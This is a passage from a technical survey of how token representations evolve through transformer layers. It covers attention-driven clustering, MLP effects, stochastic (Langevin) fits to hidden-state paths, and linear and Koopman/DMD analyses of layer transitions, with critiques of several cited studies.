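Long texts have the opposite effect. With $n$ tokens at similarity $\rho$, the softmax compares $e^\beta$ for the token itself with about $n e^{\beta\rho}$ for all the others together. The two are equal when

$$\beta = \frac{\log n}{1-\rho}.$$

Well below this threshold, each token receives nearly the average of all tokens, so a single attention layer produces almost identical outputs. Well above it, each token attends mostly to itself and the similarities hardly change. For $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is 13.8 with 1,000 tokens and 23.0 with 100,000. Rigollet connects this growth to Qwen and other long-context models that multiply attention scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$. The result concerns the attention output before the layer adds it to the residual stream, so the tokens themselves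 contract less in one layer.

### Masks and other value matrices

With a mask, the first token moves under $V$ alone. It turns towards an eigenvector of $V$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. This is either the direction $\xi$ with the largest stretch or its opposite, $-\xi$. If $V$ is the identity, the first token doesn't move and the later tokens all converge to it.

For more general value matrices, *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) sets out a conjecture that the tokens end up in two clusters, one at $\xi$ and one at $-\xi$. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproves it with two tokens in a plane. The value matrix stretches the horizontal direction by 8 and the vertical one by 3. The first token sits at $(1, 0)$ and the second at $q = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Yi chooses the query and key matrices so that the second token puts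 a weight of 1/3 on the first and 2/3 on itself. Its attention output is then

$$\tfrac13(8, 0) + \tfrac23(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2) = 2q.$$

The output points along the token's own state, so the projection removes all of it and the token stays where it is, 143 degrees from the first token and 37 degrees from $-\xi$.

This arrangement is also stable, because small displacements die out. Of 20,000 numerical runs from random starting positions, 38% ended in this kind of arrangement. With three tokens, Yi constructs a stable state in which all three point at least 90 degrees from one another. Attention therefore does not always cluster tokens at a point that $V$ determines, even with the same weights in every layer.

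The behavior changes again when the weights are random. In the model studied in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026), two tokens can either merge or end up pointing in opposite directions.

Without normalisation, states can also shrink to zero or grow without limit. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions for each case. In the simplest shrinking case, $Q$ and $K$ are the identity and $V$ is minus the identity. Each token then moves in the direction opposite to its attention-weighted average of the tokens, and all tokens converge to zero.

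### Do trained models cluster?

Geshkovski and colleagues tested their prediction on ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer and lets tokens attend to later ones. They passed a paragraph from Wikipedia through it and plotted the inner products of all pairs of tokens at each layer. More and more pairs approached an inner product of 1 through the 24th and last layer. When they kept applying the same layer up to 48 times, the clustering became stronger.

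ALBERT has an MLP, which the theory leaves out, so this result shows that clustering can still occur with one. But ALBERT is also close to the most favourable model for this test, because it shares weights across layers, as the theory assumes and most language models do not. The plots come from one paragraph of text, and the extra layers take the model outside the conditions it was trained for.

GPT-2 Medium uses a mask and has different weights in each layer. According to *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025), some of its tokens have states that are perfectly aligned with one another, while the rest stay apart. This partial collapse looks more like the theory's temporary clusters than its final state.

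Perfect alignment alone doesn't show that attention pulled the tokens together, because a large component shared by many tokens would also bring their cosine similarity close to 1. One could check for this by subtracting the average state or removing the largest coordinates before computing the similarities.

*OrthoRank* found that tokens in the Llama models it examined became more similar to the first token with depth, as the masked theory with $V$ equal to the identity predicts. A collapse onto the first token would also make all tokens similar to each other, but their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. The two observations are compatible if the pull toward the first token is weak. If every token has a cosine of 0.3 with the first and is otherwise unrelated to the rest, two ordinary tokens have a cosine of only 0.09, which other changes could easily hide.

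To match the theory more closely, Pham and colleagues constrained the weight matrices of a 24-layer model trained on WikiText so that their conditions held, then removed the MLPs and normalisation. The states shrank or grew as predicted. GPT-2 without these parts also showed the growing behaviour. This confirms the mathematics of attention, but a trained network without its MLPs and normalisation no longer computes what it learned to compute. The constrained model still formed groups of tokens with similar directions in its later layers when the MLPs and normalisation were left in place, and this result is more relevant to working models.

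Another difficulty is that clustering need not be learned. In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens also clustered with random query, key and value matrices. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing a trained model with an untrained copy on the same texts. If tokens cluster more in the untrained copy, training counteracts the tendency the theory describes.

### What the MLP can undo

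An MLP processes each token separately, but *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) points out that it can still change the distances between tokens, because it moves tokens at different points in different ways. In particle terms, it adds an external field, which acts on each particle regardless of where the others are.

Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, ask how strong this field has to be to override attention. On the unit sphere, the attention output is an average of vectors $Vx_j$, so it can't be longer than the greatest factor by which $V$ stretches any vector, written $\lVert V\rVert$. A field stronger than $\lVert V\rVert$ can therefore always override attention. They construct such a field that brings the tokens, from almost every starting arrangement, as close as desired to any chosen point, whatever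 the attention weights are. Below that strength, there are attention weights that no MLP can overcome in this way. A variant of the construction sends tokens to several chosen points, so the MLP could also keep clusters apart.

They then compared the two strengths in nanoGPT, Pythia-410M and TinyLlama-1.1B. The MLP's maximum strength exceeded the upper bound on attention's strength in several early layers of nanoGPT, and in a few middle layers and near the end of Pythia. In TinyLlama it was small in most layers but came close to the bound in the last layer. This maximum is taken over the whole sphere, and real tokens may never reach the places where the MLP is strongest. The step sizes in Llama 3.1 8B are more direct evidence that omitting the MLP matters, because the MLP moved the last token farther than attention did.

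The MLP also changes which arrangements can last. With attention alone, tokens that repel one another can settle evenly over the sphere. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, show that with an MLP, the resting states generally consist of separate points confined to parts of the sphere, so an MLP can produce clusters where attention alone would spread the tokens out.

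### Weights that change from layer to layer

The energy argument depends on the weights being fixed across layers. If each layer has its own $Q$, $K$ and $V$, it also has its own energy, and a step that raises one layer's energy may lower the next layer's. The direction in which $V$ pulls the tokens can also change at every layer. The theorem that allows queries and keys to vary avoids these problems by requiring $\beta$ and the changes to be small, but there are no long-lived clusters in that regime.

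In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) fix the attention weights, add a little noise, and train an MLP that can differ from layer to layer. Training minimises the error at the last layer plus a penalty on large MLP weights. Attention first draws the tokens into a cluster, and the penalty stays small because the MLP can remain almost inactive. The tokens stay near this cluster through the middle layers. In the final layers, the MLP can become strong enough to pull them away, towards positions that reduce the error.

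The early clustering and the long plateau follow from a bound on the best possible weights. The paper also proves that a single step of gradient descent is enough to start the escape if the tokens begin in the clustered state. The large rotation in the last layer of Pythia would fit such an escape, although the final normalisation may account for part of it. The attention weights in the paper's model are untrained, so it can't show whether the tokens would cluster if those weights were trained.

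## Fitting an equation of motion with drift and noise

Instead of deriving the motion of tokens from the formula for attention, we can record paths from a trained model and fit an equation to them. The usual choice is the Langevin equation, which physicists devised for a small particle in a fluid whose molecules keep pushing it about:

$$dx = a(x,t)\,dt + b(x,t)\,dW.$$

Here $a$ is the drift, $dW$ stands for independent Gaussian noise increments, and $b$ sets their strength. At each step of a simulated path, we move the point by $a\,\Delta t$, as in Euler's method, and add independent Gaussian noise with variance $b^2\Delta t$ to each coordinate.

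Many simulated points form a cloud with density $P(x,t)$. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, this density follows the Fokker-Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} = -\mathrm{div}(aP) + \tfrac12 \nabla^2 (b^2 P).$$

The first term on the right comes from the continuity equation and moves the density along the velocity field. The second spreads the density out. With no drift and constant $b$, the variance in each direction grows by $b^2$ per unit of time. The density evolves deterministically even though each path is random.

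### Why a deterministic network gets a noise term

As the example of two contexts showed, the noise term in a fitted equation comes from variables that the fit leaves out, such as the states of the other tokens. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, by Chorin and Stinis, treats this problem in general. Suppose we follow only three of many billiard balls on a table. The second ball hits the seventh, which later hits the third. If we watch only the three, the third ball changes direction for no visible reason, and the change depends on where the balls were some time ago. An exact equation for a few variables of a larger system therefore needs a noise term and usually also a memory term, which depends on the past values of those variables.

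The linear case, which *On the combinatorics of Lotka-Volterra equations* (2023) works through, makes both visible. Let $y$ be the variables we follow and $z$ the ones we don't:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = A_{yy}\,y + A_{yz}\,z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = A_{zy}\,y + A_{zz}\,z.$$

Solving the second equation for $z$ and inserting the result into the first gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = A_{yy}\,y(t) + \int_0^t A_{yz}\,e^{A_{zz}(t-s)}A_{zy}\,y(s)\,ds + A_{yz}\,e^{A_{zz}t}z_0.$$

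The integral is the memory term, and the last term is the "noise", which looks random only if the starting values $z_0$ are unknown.

In a model with a causal mask, we can take $y$ to be the last token's state and $z$ the states of the earlier tokens. The earlier tokens can't attend to the last one, so $A_{zy}$ is zero and the memory integral vanishes, at least in this linear picture. The noise remains, and the same $z_0$ determines it at every depth. The fit's errors at layers 6 and 7 are therefore likely to be correlated, whereas the Langevin equation assumes the noise is independent from step to step. Chorin and Stinis consider that assumption justified when the hidden variables change much faster than the visible ones. In a transformer, the earlier tokens pass through the same layers at the same pace as the last token, so there is no obvious reason to expect their states to change much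 faster.

A poor drift also inflates the noise. *Modelisation of chaotic systems with a latent Stochastic Differential Equation* (2026) fits drift and noise to chaotic but deterministic systems by minimising, for each coordinate, the average of

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{r^2}{g^2} + \log g^2\right),$$

where $r$ is the error of the predicted step and $g^2$ is the noise variance. For a given drift and constant $g$, the minimum is at $g^2 = \overline{r^2}$, so whatever the drift gets wrong becomes noise. The noise that Isobe and colleagues add to their particle model has a different meaning. It represents small errors in each token's computation, such as rounding, and doesn't depend on how well anyone has fitted a drift.

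### Estimating drift and noise from recorded paths

There is a standard way to estimate both terms without assuming a formula for either. We collect all the moments at which a path was near $x$ and look at the displacements over the following time $\tau$. Their average divided by $\tau$ estimates the drift, and their average square divided by $\tau$ estimates the noise strength $b^2$. In one dimension, the exact definitions are

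$$D_n(x) = \frac{1}{n!}\lim_{\tau\to 0}\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x(t+\tau)-x(t))^n \,\big|\, x(t)=x\big],$$

with $D_1 = a$ and $D_2 = b^2/2$. These are the first two Kramers-Moyal coefficients.

The method of Siegert, Friedrich and Peinke, in *Analysis of data sets of stochastic systems*, requires the Markov property, meaning that the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. They note that adding variables can restore this property where it fails. For a transformer, adding the states of all the other tokens would restore it, but the combined state would have millions of dimensions.

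The limit $\tau \to 0$ is also a problem, because we can't observe a transformer at intervals shorter than a layer, or at best a sublayer. For example, a particle with drift $-x$, which pulls it towards the origin, has an average displacement of $-0.63x$ over an interval of 1 and $-0.95x$ over an interval of 3, or only $-0.32x$ per unit of time. *Finite sampling interval effects in Kramers-Moyal analysis* (2009) derives such distortions exactly for known equations.

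If layers did approximate a smooth flow, the noise term would vanish as the time step $\tau$ goes to zero. A point with velocity $v$ moves by $v\tau$ in one step, and the square of this divided by $\tau$ is $v^2\tau$, which goes to zero however unpredictable $v$ is. *Estimation of Kramers-Moyal coefficients at low sampling rates* (2011) describes the same effect in processes that are Markovian only above some minimum interval. A Langevin equation can therefore approximate a smooth flow only over intervals long enough for the hidden influences to change.

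### A drift that rotates and stretches

Sarfati and colleagues fitted a Langevin equation to last-token paths, using between 3,000 and 14,000 of their 50-token pieces of *Walden*. Each state in their GPT-2 has 1,024 numbers. At each layer $t$ they put the states of all prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $M$ and took its singular value decomposition,

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, measure how far the cloud of states extends along each. $V$ gives each prompt's position along these directions. This is principal component analysis without first subtracting the average.

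They tested how many directions matter by keeping only the first $K$ after every layer and comparing the model's final probabilities with the original ones. With $K = 256$, the divergence between the two was about 10% of the divergence between unrelated prompts. The leading directions turn slowly with depth, so the cloud doesn't stay in one 256-dimensional subspace. Together, the leading directions from all 24 layers span the whole space.

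The slow turning suggested a simple drift. With primes for the later layer $t+\tau$, the model is

$$x' = U'\Sigma'\Sigma^{-1}U^\top x + w.$$

Read from right to left, the matrix product finds the state's coordinates along the old directions, multiplies each by the ratio of the new singular value to the old one, and uses the results as coordinates along the new directions. This rotates and stretches the whole cloud of states, and $w$ is whatever the transformation leaves unexplained.

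The residuals $w$ were close to Gaussian outside the early layers. Their average was near zero, nearly all the raw coordinates had the same distribution, and the variance followed

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_i) = \alpha\, e^{\lambda(t+\tau)}, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.18.$$

The variance thus grows by about 20% per layer. It depends on the layer where the prediction ends and not on where it starts.

Some of these results depend on training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were straight and almost parallel, the residuals were far from Gaussian, and their variance no longer depended on the final layer alone. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only the last 12 layers, the paths stopped moving after layer 12, probably because random layers add vectors that are tiny compared with the states built up by 12 trained layers. Strings of random tokens followed a bundle of paths much like that of real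 text, although a linear classifier could tell the two bundles apart at every layer. The common path is therefore mostly a property of the trained network and doesn't require meaningful language.

Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models gave similar residuals, except in the last layer of Mistral and both Llama 3.2 models, where the residuals differed from those in the other layers. The GPT-2 paths leave out the final normalisation. If the other models' recorded paths included it, as the Hugging Face library does by default, that could explain the difference.

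### A match that the construction guarantees

As evidence for the drift, Sarfati and colleagues show that the predicted cloud looks like the true one. They also trained a linear classifier to tell predicted states from true ones. Its accuracy was between 46% and 61%, while guessing would give 50%.

This is weak evidence, because the map would produce a matching cloud whatever the layers did. Applying it to all the prompts at once gives

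$$\tilde M = U'\Sigma'\Sigma^{-1}U^\top \, U\Sigma V^\top = U'\Sigma'V^\top,$$

$$\tilde M \tilde M^\top = U'\Sigma'^2U'^\top = M'M'^\top.$$

The predicted and true clouds have exactly the same second moments, contained in the matrix $M'M'^\top$, which fix a cloud's extent in every direction. Their averages may differ but should be close, since the states lie far from the origin in a common direction and the first singular vector captures most of that offset. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, so very little remains that it could use to separate the two clouds.

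A small example shows how bad the individual predictions can be. Suppose four tokens have one-dimensional states 1, −1, 3 and −3, and the next layer moves them to 3, −3, −1 and 1. The cloud occupies the same four points before and after, so the singular value is unchanged and the map predicts no motion. The predicted cloud matches the true one exactly, but the predictions for individual tokens have an $R^2$ of −1, much worse than guessing the average for every token.

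The same construction conflicts with the noise term. If the drift alone already gives the cloud its correct size, adding independent noise must make it too large. For the measured residuals to fit, they have to point partly back against the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde x \cdot w] = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

A Langevin equation with this drift and independent noise of the measured size therefore can't be right. An ordinary least-squares fit would avoid the problem because it shrinks its predictions where the data are hard to predict, so adding the noise would not make the total variance too large.

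It is also odd that the residual variance doesn't depend on the starting layer. A prediction from layer 10 to layer 20 would then be as accurate as one from layer 19 to layer 20. In a network that adds small steps to an existing state, one would expect the shorter prediction to be far better. A possible reason is that the map matches directions by rank. Along the $i$-th direction, the average squared residual is

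$$2(1-\rho_i)\,s_i^2,$$

where $s_i^2$ is the mean square of the true coordinate at the later layer and $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the coordinates before and after. When neighbouring directions have nearly equal singular values, a slight change in the cloud can swap or mix them, and the map then sends tokens along the wrong axis. If $\rho_i$ is near zero for many directions at any distance, the residual depends only on $s_i^2$, and so only on the later layer. Comparing the map with a least-squares fit on the same states would settle this.

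### Most of the noise goes missing

The published values of $\alpha$ need correcting. Sarfati and colleagues give 0.64 for GPT-2 and −5.4 for Llama 2 7B, but a negative $\alpha$ would make the variance negative, which is impossible. They found $\alpha$ by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the variance for each model, so these numbers are almost certainly the intercepts of those lines, and the actual factors would be $e^{0.64} \approx 1.9$ and $e^{-5.4} \approx 0.0045$. The plot for GPT-2 supports this reading. Its colour scale for the logarithm runs from about 0.5 to 2.5. In base 10, the corrected formula gives 0.4 at layer 2 and 2.2 at layer 24, while a factor of 0.64 would give about 0 and 1.7.

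A second problem doesn't depend on $\alpha$. To get a continuous equation, Sarfati and colleagues expand the variance for small $\tau$,

$$\alpha e^{\lambda(t+\tau)} \approx \alpha e^{\lambda t} + \alpha\lambda e^{\lambda t}\tau,$$

and keep only the second term, the part that grows with $\tau$. Their Langevin equation accordingly has $b^2 = \alpha\lambda e^{\lambda t}$. If we ignore the stretching by the drift, the noise that builds up over one layer is

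$$\int_t^{t+1}\alpha\lambda e^{\lambda s}\,ds = \alpha e^{\lambda(t+1)}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda}\big).$$

The measured variance over one layer is $\alpha e^{\lambda(t+1)}$. With $\lambda = 0.18$, the equation produces $1 - e^{-0.18}$, or about 16%, of that variance. Over four layers, it produces 51% of the measured variance. If the drift also enlarges variances by a factor of $e^{0.18}$ per layer, the one-layer share rises to 18%.

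Keeping only the part of the average squared displacement that grows with $\tau$ is sensible when an imperfect instrument adds an independent error to every reading. Two readings then differ even when almost no time has passed between them, so the average squared displacement doesn't go to zero with $\tau$. *Extracting strong measurement noise from stochastic series* (Lind, Haase and colleagues, 2009) studies such recordings and separates the constant part, which comes from the instrument, from the growing part, which reflects the motion. Hidden states have no instrument error, because we read off the exact numbers that the next layer receives. The constant part therefore has to come from the network or the fit, and the equation can't simply drop it.

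Sarfati and colleagues simulated the equation from layer 12 to layer 16, with ten random paths from each starting point, and the simulated clouds of points closely resembled the true ones. They showed the clouds along the first four singular directions, where the clouds are widest and noise matters least. Since the drift alone gives the right second moments, a simulation with very little noise would also resemble the true clouds. A stronger test would compare each prompt's predicted state with its true one.

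### Average paths of 25,268 vocabulary tokens

Quemy scored predictions on individual paths, but each path is an average for one vocabulary token, not the path of a single prompt. The data come from running 25,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut off after 128 tokens, through Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per state. Discarding tokens with fewer than five occurrences left 25,268 paths of 13 points each.

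Averages over few occurrences are unreliable. Quemy split each token's occurrences into two random halves and compared the averages at the final layer. For tokens with five occurrences, the resulting noise was 40% of the typical distance between different tokens. It fell to 21% for tokens with ten to a hundred occurrences and to 2% for those with more than a thousand.

Most of the fits use only 16 principal components. These keep 82.7% of the variance pooled over all layers, after rescaling each layer's cloud to the same size, but they keep just 12% of the variance at layer 0. At each layer, the model is

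$$z^{l+1} = z^l + a_l(z^l) + \sqrt{D_l(z^l)}\,\xi^l,$$

where $z$ is the reduced state, $\xi^l$ is a fresh Gaussian draw and $D_l$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which can make it stronger in some directions than in others. Quemy compared three estimates of the drift:

- The local (Kramers-Moyal) estimate finds the 64 nearest training tokens and uses the average and covariance of their steps. It skips the limit $\tau\to0$ and takes one layer as the interval.
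- The affine estimate fits one matrix and one fixed vector per layer by least squares.
- The quadratic estimate adds all products of two coordinates to the affine fit, which gives 153 coefficients for each of the 16 outputs.

On the held-out fifth of the tokens, the local estimate explained 54% to 96% of the variance of the steps, depending on the layer. Its $R^2$ was higher than the affine map's at 11 of 12 layers, and the quadratic estimate's was higher at all 12, although much of that advantage comes from the shape of the point cloud in 16 dimensions.

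The local estimate needs close neighbours, which become rarer as dimensions are added. When the number of components increased from 8 to 64, the radius of the 64-token neighbourhood grew from 11% to 28% of the radius of the cloud. The local estimate beat the affine map at every layer with 8 components, but at only one layer with 64. Using more neighbours made the estimate worse because the added neighbours were even farther away.

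### The noise model can decide the contest

$R^2$ tests only the drift. To test drift and noise together, Quemy computed the log probability density, in nats, that each model assigned to the true steps. Each extra nat multiplies the density by $e$, or about 2.7. The local estimate scored 8.4 to 29.1 nats more per step than a Gaussian that ignores the token's position.

The comparison with the affine map depends on whether each model's noise has a diagonal or a full covariance. A diagonal covariance treats the 16 noise coordinates as independent, while a full one allows them to be correlated.

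| Noise of the local estimate | Competing model | Layers where the local estimate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Affine drift, diagonal noise | 12 of 12 |
| Diagonal | Affine drift, full noise | 4 of 12 |
| Diagonal | Same average step for every token, full noise | 8 of 12 |
| Full | Affine drift, full noise | 12 of 12 |

The third row is calculated from the published scores, although the text gives the number of wins as nine. With either count, a model that doesn't use the token's position can beat one that does, just by fitting the shape of the noise better. Giving only one of the two drifts a full covariance could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which drift is better. When both had a full covariance, the local estimate scored 1.1 to 7.6 nats better than the affine map.

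These results are also evidence against the assumption, made in the equation for *Walden*, that noise is equally strong everywhere and in all directions. The comparison is indirect because the residuals of averaged paths in a few components may be distributed differently from those of single paths in raw coordinates.

### Simulated paths bunch together

Quemy then tested whether the fitted equation could generate whole paths. Each simulated token started at a real layer-0 state and took 12 steps, with a new random draw at each. The simulated tokens were too close together. Their spread was 0.53 of the true spread in the middle of the network, rose to 0.87 by the last layer before the final normalisation, and fell to about 0.25 after the last step.

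The simulated cloud more likely shrinks because the simulation draws fresh residuals at each layer, whereas a real token's residuals at different layers are related. Repeated local averaging might also shrink a cloud, but it is a less likely cause because the same procedure enlarged an artificial cloud that should have kept its size to 2.0 times its original spread. A chain of the fitted affine maps also enlarged the real cloud, to 1.7 times.

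We can see how this affects the spread by adding up $n$ residuals, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and with correlation $c$ between any two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1 + \dots + w_n) = n\sigma^2\big(1 + (n-1)c\big).$$

Independent draws lack the factor in brackets, so with six layers and a correlation of 0.5, their spread would be $1/\sqrt{3.5} \approx 0.53$ times the true spread. This estimate ignores the drift's effect on the cloud, so the exact agreement is a coincidence, but moderate correlations are clearly enough to explain the bunching.

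Quemy tested the explanation by giving each simulated token the whole sequence of residuals from one real token. The drift and the overall size of the noise stayed the same. The simulated spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the true spread at the first 11 layers, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 times with residuals drawn independently. The last step still roughly halved this ratio, to 0.47.

This is good evidence that the residuals persist across layers, as the theory of left-out variables predicts. It doesn't yet give a usable equation, because the repaired simulation uses noise taken from real paths.

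Quemy interprets the persistent part as token identity. Using only 16 components probably contributes to it too, since they omit 88% of the variance at layer 0 and the residual stream can carry the omitted part forward to influence every later step. Sampling error may also matter for rare tokens. The path of a token with five occurrences averages the same five contexts at every layer, so unusual contexts can cause related errors along the whole path. Repeating the simulation with common tokens only, and with more components, would show how much of the persistent part remains.

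### What stays in order

If tokens have a persistent identity, they should keep some of their properties as they move through the network. Quemy ranked all the tokens at each layer by the cosine similarity between their state and the average direction of the cloud. The ranks at the first and last layers had a correlation of 0.76.

A second measure, the intraclass correlation, uses all 13 states. After a property is standardised at each layer, the measure gives the share of its variance that lies between tokens rather than within one token's path. It is 1 if every token keeps the same relative value at every layer. It was 0.75 for the cosine with the average direction, and between 0.79 and 0.87 for local density, which is based on the distance to a token's tenth-nearest neighbour. Both results held on a second collection of texts and in the larger Pythia-410M.

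Other properties were less stable. In Pythia-160M, the rank correlation between the lengths of the states in the first and last layers was −0.17. For a measure of how evenly a state spreads over its coordinates, the correlation was −0.59, and most of the reversal occurred in the last layer. In Pythia-410M the same correlations were +0.47 and +0.59, so neither pattern is general.

Word frequency could produce part of the stability. At every layer, a token's average over five contexts has a large random error, while an average over thousands has almost none. This error tends to push a rare token's average away from other tokens and from the average direction. Rare tokens would then rank low on both properties throughout the network, even if the layers did nothing to preserve their ranks. Comparing tokens with similar numbers of occurrences would separate this effect from a real property of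 the flow.

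## How much of a layer's step is linear

Quemy's quadratic drift predicted the steps of averaged paths better than an affine map did at every layer of Pythia-160M. Other studies report that the transition from one layer to the next is almost perfectly linear, with scores around 0.99. Most of the apparent conflict arises because those studies predicted the next state, which is largely a copy of the previous one, whereas Quemy predicted only the step.

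### Maps that jump over layers

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) studied what a model would predict from an early hidden state if it skipped the remaining layers. For each pair of layers, they used least squares on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences to fit a matrix that estimates the later state from the earlier one. The matrix acts on a single token's state, so it can't include the specific information that attention in the layers between would bring in from other tokens. They compared these estimates with copying the early state unchanged, as the logit lens does.

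In a 48-layer GPT-2, the matrices beat copying at every layer. Up to layer 44, their accuracy in predicting the model's top-ranked next token was more than 20 percentage points higher. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, copying failed between most layers while the matrices still worked. The layers therefore apply a fairly consistent linear transformation on top of the copy. But this transformation is far from the whole computation, since the matrices predicted GPT-2's top-ranked token from early layers only 28% to 45% of the time.

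Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, turned the same kind of regression into a score. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the states of many tokens at two neighbouring layers, after subtracting each layer's average. Then

$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \frac{\lVert XA - Y \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

"Your Transformer is Secretly Linear" scores each layer by the $R^2$ of the best linear map from one state to the next. The formula as written fits and scores the map on the same tokens, so it is informative only with many more tokens than dimensions. The score was close to 1 at the layers of every model tested, including GPT, Llama and OPT models. It fell considerably when the previous state was subtracted and only the step was scored. The paper attributes the high scores partly to the small size of each layer's output compared with the residual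 stream.

### Why the next state is easier to predict

We can work out exactly how the two scores are related. Suppose an affine map predicts the next state as $Ah_l + b$. Subtracting $h_l$ gives a prediction of the step, $(A - I)h_l + b$, with exactly the same error:

$$h_{l+1} - (Ah_l + b) = v_l - \big((A-I)h_l + b\big).$$

The two $R^2$ values divide this error by different variances, so

$$1 - R^2_{\text{state}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v_l)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_{l+1})}\,\big(1 - R^2_{\text{step}}\big).$$

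If the step has 2% of the variance of the next state, a map that explains half of the step's variance explains 99% of the next state's variance.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the linearity of the states fell during pretraining, while the linearity of the steps rose during fine-tuning. By the same formula, the linearity of the states would also fall if training made the steps larger relative to the states, even if the steps stayed equally linear.

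### Features that layers carry forward

A linear map may predict some parts of a state much better than others. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, examined this in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers per state. They fitted affine maps across one or more layers, sometimes limiting the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it can use. They scored the predictions along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few active "features" from a large learned dictionary.

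Szablewski and Masiak call a feature transported if the map predicts its strength well, and synthesised if it doesn't. Many features at layer 10 had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier. Scores fell over longer jumps and were generally lower in later layers. A layer can also build a new feature as a linear combination of old ones, and Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that they therefore undercount synthesised features. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a method with a similar premise, which subtracts an affine prediction from a later layer's state and treats the remainder as newly added information.

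To estimate how many directions take part in transport, Szablewski and Masiak matched directions in the two layers so that their correlations $\rho_i$ were as high as possible, and computed

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}.$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ was 2,198 for a jump of one layer, 1,453 for seven and 1,291 for ten. It measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are, so it would be 2,304, the full width of the model, even if every correlation were only 0.1.

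They also replaced real states with the predicted ones and measured perplexity. They report an increase of at most 13.5%, for a ten-layer jump with every position replaced, and call it marginal. They give the worst possible perplexity as 12.4529, but this must be a log-perplexity, because setting every state to zero makes all tokens equally likely and 12.4529 is the natural logarithm of 256,000, the size of Gemma's vocabulary. If the 13.5% is a share of the largest possible increase, as their other percentages are, and the unedited model has a log-perplexity of 3, the replacement adds about 1.3 to the log-perplexity. That multiplies ordinary perplexity by about 3.6, which is too large an increase to call marginal.

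### The Koopman operator

A nonlinear system can become linear if we describe it with more quantities. Take a point $(x, y)$ that moves according to

$$x' = 0.5x, \qquad y' = 0.8y + x^2.$$

The square makes this nonlinear. Now add a third quantity, $z = x^2$. Since $x$ halves at every step, $z$ falls to a quarter, and we get

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ z \end{pmatrix}.$$

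Both descriptions take (2, 1) to (1, 4.8). The second uses a single matrix, whose eigenvalues, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, determine how fast the different parts of the motion decay.

The Koopman operator generalises this. An observable $g$ is any function that assigns a number to a state, such as a coordinate or its square. If $F$ moves each state one step forward, the operator turns $g$ into the function that gives the value of $g$ after the step:

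$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

This is linear in $g$ even if $F$ is not, because the value of a sum of two observables after a step is the sum of their values after that step. But the space of all observables has infinitely many dimensions. The example needed only three observables because the next value of each is a linear combination of the same three. Most systems have no such short list, so a finite matrix is only an approximation.

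### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition, or DMD, estimates such a matrix from data. In its simplest form, the observables are just the coordinates of the state, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Put many states side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the states one layer later in the matching columns of $Y$.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of $X$ and keep the $r$ largest singular values, so that $X \approx U\Sigma V^\top$.
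3. Compute $\tilde A = U^\top Y V \Sigma^{-1}$, a small $r \times r$ matrix that moves states forward within the $r$ directions.
4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda$ and eigenvectors $w$ of $\tilde A$, and turn each $w$ into a direction in activation space, $\phi = YV\Sigma^{-1}w$.

The directions $\phi$ are the modes. At each layer, the fitted map multiplies the part of a state along a mode by $\lambda$, and a pair of complex eigenvalues produces a rotation. When the observables are just the plain coordinates, DMD is a linear regression of limited rank, without the extra quantities that made the example linear.

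### One operator for all layers

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied linear DMD to seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts were 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each subject, they fitted one rank-100 operator to the transitions at all layers together.

In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the score was about 0.99 for the transitions between layers 3 and 33. It was −0.04, 0.35 and 0.48 for the first three transitions, and 0.73 for the last. The other models showed a similar pattern. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the interior of a transformer is nearly linear, with the nonlinearity concentrated at the two ends.

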